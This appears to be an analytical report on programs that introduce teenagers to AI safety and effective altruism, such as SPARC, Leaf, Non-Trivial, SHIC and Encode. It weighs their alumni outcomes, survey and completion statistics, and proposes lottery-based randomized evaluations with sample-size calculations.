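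Wang remembers the organizers as older and much smarter than he was. They told him that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was among the most important things to work on, and they were already debating whether it would lead to dangerous AI. Wang knew little about deep learning, so he spent a year studying it and training networks in his dorm room. For one of them, he took the code from an image recognition tutorial and changed only the data, replacing the pictures with photos of faces. Twelve hours later he had a system that recognized emotions better than existing methods. He concluded that data mattered enormously and that very few smart people were working on it.

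Wang started Scale AI in 2016. The company organizes people to label and produce training data, and by 2024 about 100,000 people were doing expert work for it, largely to improve language models. In 2025 Meta decided to put Wang in charge of a new laboratory for building superintelligence (Goldman, 2025, *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*).

Whether Wang's career is a good outcome for SPARC depends on the program's goals. Davey reports that the founders thought AI was more likely to be safe if more of its developers were thoughtful and broad-minded, and that instructors encouraged students to do good in any field. The founders could reasonably count a student who reached the top of the industry as a success. Open Philanthropy hoped participants would learn about effective altruism and the problems it considers important, and Wang evidently did.

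A donor who funded the camp to reduce AI risk has more reason to worry. Wang says that the camp convinced him deep learning was important, and that he responded by removing one of the main obstacles to making it more powerful. If he is right that few capable people were working on data, he probably sped up AI development more than an extra engineer at an established laboratory would have.

Wang's defenders could reply that someone else might have started a similar company within a year or two. They could also say that developers need human judgments to make models safer, since Christiano's best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. And they could argue that Meta would have hired somebody to run its laboratory, so it may be better to have a person who heard the arguments about safety at 17. That last argument depends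 on the decisions Wang makes there, and the fact that he attended a camp is not evidence about them.

People who work at companies building frontier AI may do safety research there. Neel Nanda, who credits ESPR with influencing his career, does so at Google DeepMind. Programs that publish lists of alumni could therefore say what kind of work each person at an AI company does, since a list that counted them all as successes or left them all out would mislead donors.

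Teaching staff also influence what students do afterwards. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, taught at SPARC, and Anthropic has supplied guest speakers more recently. A student who sees admired teachers both warn about AI and build it will naturally assume that building it is a good response to the danger. Many people in AI safety agree, because they think careful developers should be leading the field. Others think this mainly speeds up the race. Organizers should have students debate the question openly, with a speaker from each side, before any of them has a job offer.

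### Encode and school clubs

Policy work doesn't require years of technical training, and Sneha Revanur began it at 15 or 16. She founded Encode, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020 while in high school in California. By the time she was 19, it had more than 1,200 young members on every inhabited continent, according to Normandie pour la Paix's *Sneha Revanur*. She has become more worried about large-scale, catastrophic harm from AI over time, according to the encyclopedia article *Sneha Revanur*.

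Encode now resembles a professional advocacy group. Three of the nine people on its staff page in early 2026 were students, including Revanur, who was in her last year at Stanford. The others included a lawyer who had worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and a former legislative aide who was the lead staffer on SB 53, California's law requiring developers of the most advanced models to be more open about safety.

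Encode reports that it helped advance SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another law on advanced models, and helped defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation. It also campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and has challenged OpenAI's plans to restructure its nonprofit. Many other groups lobbied on these measures, so outsiders can't tell how much difference Encode made. The Federation of American Scientists gave Revanur a civil society award for Encode's federal work, announced in *FAS AI Impact Awards Presented to Advocates, Entrepreneurs, Industry Experts, and Policymakers*.

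Revanur started Encode herself, and it is not known to have come from any of the camps or courses, but at least one Leaf or Non-Trivial alumnus has since had a role there. A program that sends students into campaigning should prepare them for public disagreement, which can come up when they later apply for jobs, and should make sure that parents know about any travel or media interviews.

Some young campaigners address both present and future harms. In October 2026 a youth-led AI safety group listed preventing catastrophic risk among its top goals, along with protection from digital fakes, safer product design and freedom for states to pass their own laws (Gold, 2026, *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*).

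A student who wants to do something smaller could start a club at school. Encode has a chapter program, which a Cornell student built up over several years, and has developed online lessons for students and teachers. Alsoby's *Student Voices in AI Club* describes a 12-week club that MIT's Media Lab has been piloting with American school districts. Students find out what people in their community think about AI at school and then propose guidelines. The club deals with AI use in schools, and adults designed it, so it is only a partial model for student-run AI safety clubs, which are poorly documented.

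If a school club begins with 25 members and keeps them at the rate seen at Georgia Tech, four or fewer will still be active after the introductory sessions. The founder will also graduate within a year or two, so one of the remaining members should be a younger student who starts leading meetings early. A program can help by sharing its discussion materials with alumni and by asking a teacher to supervise the club, which a student may find awkward to do alone.

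### Students who choose another field

Yan Zhang hoped that SPARC's alumni would become leaders in AI, academia, medicine or law and then help one another across those fields. That only works if the ones who go into medicine still feel welcome, and a future doctor will soon stop reading messages to alumni if they all advertise AI safety jobs.

SPARC has helped former students run mathematics competitions at their colleges and set up retreats for programmers and writers. It has also helped international and lower-income alumni apply to American colleges, which is useful even to those who don't pursue an interest in AI. ESPR planned a more ambitious project, a residency program for alumni in London, which was to receive part of a $4,715,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. A residency gives people time to work near each other, but it suits people who can move temporarily better than those with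 a fixed university timetable.

A less expensive version would give every alumnus the same access to reunions, small grants and references, whatever they study. Staff could ask alumni once a year which subjects they want to hear about, and let them stop hearing about AI without leaving the group. A student who has chosen medicine would benefit most from talking to an older alumnus who is a doctor. Staff might mention pandemic preparedness, a medical problem the program has already taught, and leave the choice to the student.

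Interests also change after the first year or two. Chen wrote about what SPARC had taught him, then added in 2018 that the description seemed much less accurate because his views and values had changed. A program that sorts its alumni at 17 into future safety researchers and everyone else will misclassify many in both groups. An organizer can check for this by counting how many of the last 20 recipients of grants or speaking invitations work on something other than AI.

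## Measuring whether a program works

A funder who asks whether a program works usually wants to know its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what its students did and what they would have done without it. Organizers can ask students whether they liked the program, ask whether their plans changed, find out what they did later, compare that with what similar students who didn't attend did, or assign places by lottery and follow everyone who entered. Each method gives better evidence than the one before it but takes more work.

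### Satisfaction and completion

Students rate these programs highly. Leaf reports that in 2026 its students rated how likely they were to recommend their course at 8.6 out of 10 in winter and 8.7 in summer. At Non-Trivial, the ratings were 8.8 for the Research Foundations Program and 9.2 for the fellowship. In 2024, Jamie Harris compared Leaf's ratings with those of EA Global (a series of effective altruism conferences), MATS and other programs, and found Leaf's similar or better. Because conferences, research training for adults and courses for teenagers all get about 9, the ratings don't help a funder choose between them.

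Organizers can learn more from the questions that get lower scores. Non-Trivial's 2024 Fellows gave a score of 9.2 for whether the program had made them confident they could make a difference, but only 7.5 for whether they expected to stay in touch with friends they had made. The second score was up from 6.3 the year before, and organizers can raise it further by giving students more time together.

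Students who drop out often never see the final feedback form. If none of the 115 students who didn't finish the Research Foundations Program in 2026 gave a rating, and they would have given 5 on average, the average rating from everyone accepted would be 8.0 instead of 8.8.

Politeness is less likely to inflate completion rates, but the rates depend on whom the organizer counts. Leaf reported that 87 percent of students earned certificates in winter 2026 and 76 percent in summer. The winter figure is a share of the 368 students who enrolled, according to *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort*, while the summer figure is apparently a share of everyone Leaf accepted. In summer, Leaf accepted 13.5 percent of 3,580 applicants, and 364 students earned certificates. If Leaf accepted 482 students, both the 13.5 percent and the 76 percent are correct after rounding, and no other whole number fits both.

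| Program, 2026 | Accepted | Finished | Share of accepted | Share of enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, winter | About 437 | 320 | 73% | 87% |
| Leaf, summer | About 482 | 364 | 76% | Not published |
| Non-Trivial Research Foundations | 532 | 417 | 78% | Not published |
| Non-Trivial Fellowship | 137 | 125 | 91% | Not published |

Leaf's completion rate rose slightly between winter and summer when both are measured the same way. If 84 percent of accepted students enrolled in summer, as in winter, about 90 percent of those who enrolled finished. Programs should publish how many students they accepted, how many enrolled and how many finished, so that readers can calculate completion as a share of either accepted or enrolled students.

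A high completion rate is weak evidence that students found the course worth continuing, because these programs choose students partly for their drive, and many of those students would finish almost any course they started.

### Reported changes of plan

Leaf's winter students rated the change in their career plans at 5.1 on average, just below the scale's midpoint of 5.5, and nearly half chose a number above 5. These figures don't show how many students changed direction. If 48 percent chose 9 and the rest averaged 1.5, the overall average would be 5.1, and about half of the students would have changed their plans dramatically. If 48 percent chose 6 and the rest averaged about 4.3, the average would also be 5.1, but hardly anyone would have changed much. An organizer should therefore publish how many students chose each number.

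The rise from 4.7 in the previous cohort is also hard to interpret, because the winter cohort was Leaf's first international one and because the rise could be due to chance. If about 250 students answered the first time and 320 the second, and individual answers typically varied by 2.5 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.4 points, as large as the rise.

A better method is to have students write down the degree and career they are considering before the course starts and again when it ends. Someone who doesn't know which answer came first can then judge how much the two answers differ. The answers also show whether a student adopted a plan to work on AI safety or gave one up, which a 1-to-10 rating of how much their plans changed can't.

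People's opinions can shift after very little teaching. In *Learning Longtermism to Cultivate Pro-Future Attitudes and Action*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) found that texts and videos about longtermism influenced people's beliefs, the policies they supported and their donations. If a video can do this, a five-week course almost certainly can too. An organizer who finds such a change should ask the same questions again a year later to see whether it has lasted.

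A large trial in India shows why the later questions matter. Asri, Asri and Hoeffler randomly chose which schools would offer a career program and followed over 6,000 students, most of them girls. *Unlocking young women's minds at scale* describes the program as ten hours long, split into 15 sessions in which students explored their strengths, interests and career options. Asri, Asri and Hoeffler (2026) report in *Unlocking young women's potential* that students planned more for the future and gave more weight to their own interests when thinking about careers. But in the medium term there was no evidence that they invested more in education or skills.

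If the researchers had asked only about plans, they would have reported a success. In *Can school-based career guidance increase young women's labour force participation*, a summary for a general audience, Asri, Asri and Hoeffler explain that lasting structural constraints kept higher aspirations from turning into action. Students at Leaf probably face fewer obstacles, since many go on to famous universities and can apply for a different degree if they want one. They may act on their new plans more often than the Indian students did, but Leaf can find out only by checking what they do.

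### What students do later

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), the earlier schools program, judged itself mainly by what students did after its workshops, and the results led it to stop. In 2018 its instructors gave 106 workshops to 2,580 students at 40 institutions, mostly high schools around Vancouver. Just over half of the students had a single session of about 80 minutes, in which they compared three or four charities, chose one to receive a donation, and then heard the core ideas of effective altruism. The others typically had three sessions, which added exercises on comparing global problems and a discussion of careers.

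In *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations*, Bullock and Low report that one of the team's three measures of success was demand from schools. A quarter of the schools the team contacted booked a workshop, which was more than expected. Another measure was a survey of students before and after the workshop. Students showed small but statistically significant improvements in knowledge, attitudes and values on most questions, though the team suspected that some were giving the answers they thought the instructors wanted.

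The third and most important measure was whether students stayed involved. SHIC invited 508 students to advanced workshops in central Vancouver. Seventeen expressed interest, and five came to the first workshop in November. Two of those five returned in December, on a cold, wet Sunday morning, and nobody new came. SHIC also emailed a survey to 388 students three months after their workshops, but only 37 started it, too few to show whether the earlier changes had lasted.

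The team had three possible explanations. Students might have been interested but hard to reach, since teenagers rarely read email and the staff thought it inappropriate to contact minors through social media. They might have wanted to come but been too busy. Or they might have been less interested than their surveys and behavior in class suggested. Bullock and Low guessed that all three were partly true.

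Sixty-two percent of the email addresses SHIC collected came from students who had been required to give one, so many of the people it invited had never asked to hear more. If the invitations were split in the same proportion, about 190 went to students who had volunteered an address. Even if all five attendees were among them, fewer than 3 percent of that group came.

One commenter, frustrated by the decision to stop, argued that SHIC had failed to find strong evidence that its workshops worked, which is different from finding that they didn't work. The commenter thought that low engagement was to be expected and that the team should have kept improving the program. The commenter also saw a double standard, because many of the same donors fund work on preventing extinction whose effects nobody can measure. Another reader answered that it is reasonable to expect more evidence from an education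 project, because asking students what they have done is much easier than measuring a change in the risk of extinction. Low replied that the team and its funders had compared SHIC with other uses of their time and money and decided that it probably wasn't worth continuing.

The critic is right that the low attendance is weak evidence about long-term effects, since someone who chooses a better charity at 30 because of a workshop at 17 might never have gone to a second workshop. But it is good evidence about how many students were eager to continue. If one in ten of those invited had been, that would have been about 50 students, and 12 or 13 would have come even if only a quarter could make the date.

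SHIC kept sending out its three-month survey, and eventually 58 of 662 students started it. Four described something they had done or tried to do, such as holding a yard sale for a malaria charity or giving up meat. These replies show that a workshop can affect a student, but there are too few to estimate how often that happens.

When a reader asked how the team could have learned this sooner, a staff member replied that they had spent the first months of 2018 getting into schools and running surveys, and had not planned how to keep students involved. The team should have set its criteria for success at the start. Low later compared SHIC with similar projects and concluded that school outreach might work better if it attracted very promising students to a longer program, which is roughly what Leaf and Non-Trivial now do.

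Leaf has had far more success than SHIC getting students to take a next step. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* reports that in early 2024, 68 percent of the Fellows on Leaf's AI course signed up for a follow-up program, compared with 32 percent on its mathematics and history courses. Leaf's students had applied and finished a five-week course, while most of SHIC's had encountered the program through a visitor to their class. Signing up online is also much easier than traveling across a city on a weekend, so Leaf should count how many of those who signed up finished the follow-up program.

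In 2024, Non-Trivial surveyed 454 former participants (176 Fellows from its first years and 278 Finalists from that year). It received 164 replies, a response rate of 36 percent, which was far higher than SHIC's. According to *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial*, some promising alumni credited the program with helping them have more impact. The staff acknowledged that the program's impact was hard to assess so early because participants usually need several years before they can help solve major problems.

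Suppose half of those who replied, or 82 people, said that the program had changed what they did. The true share could be anywhere from 18 percent, if none of the 290 people who didn't reply would have said the same, to 82 percent, if all of them would have. It is probably closer to 18 percent, because people who benefited a lot from a program are more likely to answer its emails. A program can narrow the range by choosing 40 of the people who didn't reply at random and phoning them until most have answered.

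Even a complete survey would not measure what students would have done without the program. After its summer 2025 cohort, Leaf wrote that it planned to track its alumni's choices of university, career and cause. Lists of alumni in AI safety roles are useful, but some of those people would have found the field anyway. Asking alumni how much the program changed their path doesn't solve the problem, since they can only guess what they would have done otherwise.

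### Accepted and narrowly rejected students

In 2023 Leaf tried to estimate what its students would have done without its program. Harris and the researcher Michael Noetel surveyed applicants to the Changemakers Fellowship, Leaf's one-week residential program that August. Three months after the program, they compared the students Leaf had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected. The two groups should have been fairly similar, because the rejected students had also wanted to attend and had nearly qualified. Harris and Noetel also adjusted statistically for the remaining differences.

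The disappointing results led Harris to stop running residential programs. Leaf has said there was some evidence of positive changes, but it hasn't published their size, the response rates or the margins of error. Harris offered to share a 50-page internal document with people who explained why they wanted it. When a reader later asked for more public data, Leaf gave a few figures for its 2024 courses and offered the rest on request. Other organizers could use the results of the 2023 study to decide whether to run a camp.

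The study was almost certainly too small to find a modest effect. Leaf had about 50 places, and 54 accepted students returned consent forms. If 50 people in each group had replied, the study would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share of students who did something. For a four-in-five chance, the share would have had to rise to about 45 percent. David Moss of Rethink Priorities made a similar point about another of Harris's surveys. If 7 of 63 respondents (11 percent) give an answer, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 21 percent (*Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*).

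Many of the accepted students had also encountered the ideas before they arrived, and 36 of the 54 had already heard of effective altruism. While applications were open, Leaf said it expected to admit some of the most promising students from its earlier online programs and a few who had attended the previous summer. Harris later concluded that some of the best participants had gained about as much from those online programs or from Non-Trivial as from the residential program. The study therefore measured what a week at a residential program added for a group that included many students already familiar with the ideas, and newcomers might have changed more.

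The rejected students could look for alternatives. Leaf ran an online history course that November, around the time of the follow-up. If a rejected applicant took it, the comparison would have made the residential program look less effective.

Other flaws would have made the program look better than it was. Leaf accepted the students who seemed stronger, and statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences. Rejection may also have discouraged some students from pursuing the subject or from answering Leaf's survey truthfully. Harris's conclusion is more believable because the results disappointed him despite these biases in the program's favor.

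A residential program costs much more than an online course, so he needed to know whether it was much better, whereas a scientist might want to know whether it was better at all. A study of 100 students can rule out a very large effect while leaving a small one in doubt, and that may have been enough for his decision. Few organizers have tested their own program this seriously, and even fewer have changed their plans because of the results.

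### What randomized trials have shown

Organizers can avoid most of these problems by using a lottery to decide who gets a place. If the groups are large enough, the winners and losers will start out with about the same average ability, motivation and family background, and will also be similar in traits that nobody has measured. If the winners later behave differently, the program is the likely reason.

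Educate!, a nonprofit that teaches leadership and entrepreneurship in Ugandan secondary schools, tested its 18-month program by randomly assigning 48 schools either to run it or to go without it (Educate!, 2015). Students answered a survey before the program started and another as soon as they graduated from it. Researchers followed up in 2017, four years after the program ended (IPA, *Using Evidence to Inform a Leadership and Social Entrepreneurship Training*). Girls who had taken part were 25 percent more likely than girls in the comparison group to enroll in university, and 22 percent more likely to choose a business or STEM degree (Educate!, *Impact Evaluation Results*). These are relative increases, not percentage points.

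The Ugandan program ran for 18 months and the Indian one for ten hours, which may explain why only the first is known to have changed what students did years later. The countries, students and measures also differed, so the two trials don't show how long a program has to be. But the Indian result is more worrying for organizers of short courses.

SHIC worked with 40 institutions in 2018, almost as many as Educate! had in its trial. It could have randomly assigned schools to spring or fall visits and compared the two groups over the summer. A commenter suggested having teachers give out follow-up surveys or set quiz questions to see what students remembered, which would have reached far more students than email did.

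Programs with more applicants than places can choose participants at random. In *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, Athey and Palikot (2022) used lotteries to assign places in two oversubscribed programs for women in Poland who wanted to work in technology. After twelve months, employment in technology was 15 percentage points higher among women offered mentoring, and 11 points higher among those offered a program in which they built up evidence of their skills.

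The trial also showed who benefited most. An algorithm that used the results to assign women to the two programs did 86 percent better than random assignment and 11 percent better than experts who had chosen women for the mentoring. Leaf and Non-Trivial put a lot of effort into choosing students but don't know which ones gain most from their courses, and a lottery could help them find out.

### A lottery for borderline applicants

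Organizers can accept the strongest applicants, reject those who are clearly unsuitable, and hold a lottery only for the students in between, whom they can't rank reliably anyway.

The number of students needed depends on how large a change the organizer wants to detect. Suppose that without the program, 20 percent of borderline applicants would do something relevant within two years, such as joining a university AI safety group or starting a research project, and that the program raises this to 30 percent. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

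n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With shares of 0.2 and 0.3:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

So the test needs about 290 students who get a place and 290 who don't. Smaller changes need far larger groups.

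| Share without the program | Share with the program | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,310 |

The last row could describe the share of people who take a job in AI safety. Doubling that share from 1 to 2 percent would be impressive, but a program would need more than 4,600 people in its lottery to detect the increase. Organizers should therefore choose a more common outcome as their main measure, such as taking a further course or doing research, even though it is only a step toward the careers some donors care about.

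The test needs more students if some don't enroll or don't answer the survey. If only 84 percent of lottery winners enrolled, as in Leaf's winter cohort, a 10-point effect on those who enrolled would average 8.4 points across all winners, and each group would need about 400 people. If 70 percent of them answered the survey two years later, each group would need about 580.

Leaf could reach that number in three cohorts the size of summer 2026. In each, it would accept its 288 strongest applicants directly and enter the next 388 in a draw for the remaining 194 places. The lottery would work like this:

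1. Before applications open, the organizer publishes the main outcome, the size of the lottery and the planned analysis, so that nobody can later pick whichever result looks best.
2. The application form explains the lottery and asks students and parents for permission to contact them after two and five years. It also asks for an email address that will still work when the student leaves school.
3. Staff rank the applicants and decide who enters the draw. Someone outside the program draws the names.
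4. The researchers keep every student in the group the lottery put them in. They count a winner who never enrolls as a winner, and a loser who joins another program as a loser.
5. An outside researcher sends both groups the same survey after two years and again after five, and pays everyone who answers the same amount.
6. Someone who doesn't know which students won classifies what they have done.

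The fourth rule keeps the groups comparable. Winners who drop out are probably less motivated than those who stay, so leaving them out would make the program look better than it is.

SHIC tried giving a few randomly chosen students who completed its post-program survey money to donate to charity, and noticed no difference. Paying every student directly may work better. At $20 per reply, two surveys of 1,160 people would cost about $32,000 if 70 percent answered each one. That is slightly more than Leaf's combined surplus from its two 2026 cohorts, so a funder would probably have to pay for the study.

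Students who lost the draw could still work through a Leaf course alone, as rejected applicants do now. The test would then measure what the calls, deadlines and facilitators add to free lessons, which is useful because those extras account for much of the cost. Leaf shouldn't stop these students from applying elsewhere, but it should ask what else they did. It couldn't promise them a place in the next cohort, because once they took the course there would be no comparison group.

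The surveys should measure harm as well as benefits. Both groups could answer questions about anxiety, grades and friendships, and write short cases for and against the view that AI might cause human extinction. If the students who won a place were more worried and no better at explaining the opposing view, the organizer would have a serious reason to change the course.

A student who applies at 16 will be 18 at the two-year follow-up survey and 21 at the five-year one. The two-year survey can show whether the program affected what they chose to study, and the five-year survey whether they went on to relevant research or work. Five-year results for a 2027 cohort would arrive in 2032. A funder who expects transformative AI before then should pay mainly for the two-year survey.

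The results would apply only to borderline applicants. Some organizers think most of their impact comes from a few exceptional students, who would never enter the draw. Leaf could include some of these students by also drawing lots among its top applicants, but it would have to reject people it very much wanted, and it would still need hundreds of top applicants.

Effects are harder to measure at camps because camps are small. A camp that filled half its 30 places by lottery would need 19 years to get 290 winners. If SPARC, ESPR and PAIR combined their lotteries, they would have about 45 winners a year and could detect a rise from 20 to 40 percent after two summers. That is a very large effect, but a place at a camp can cost thousands of dollars, and a donor who pays that much for the sake of students' later careers has good reason to expect an effect that large.
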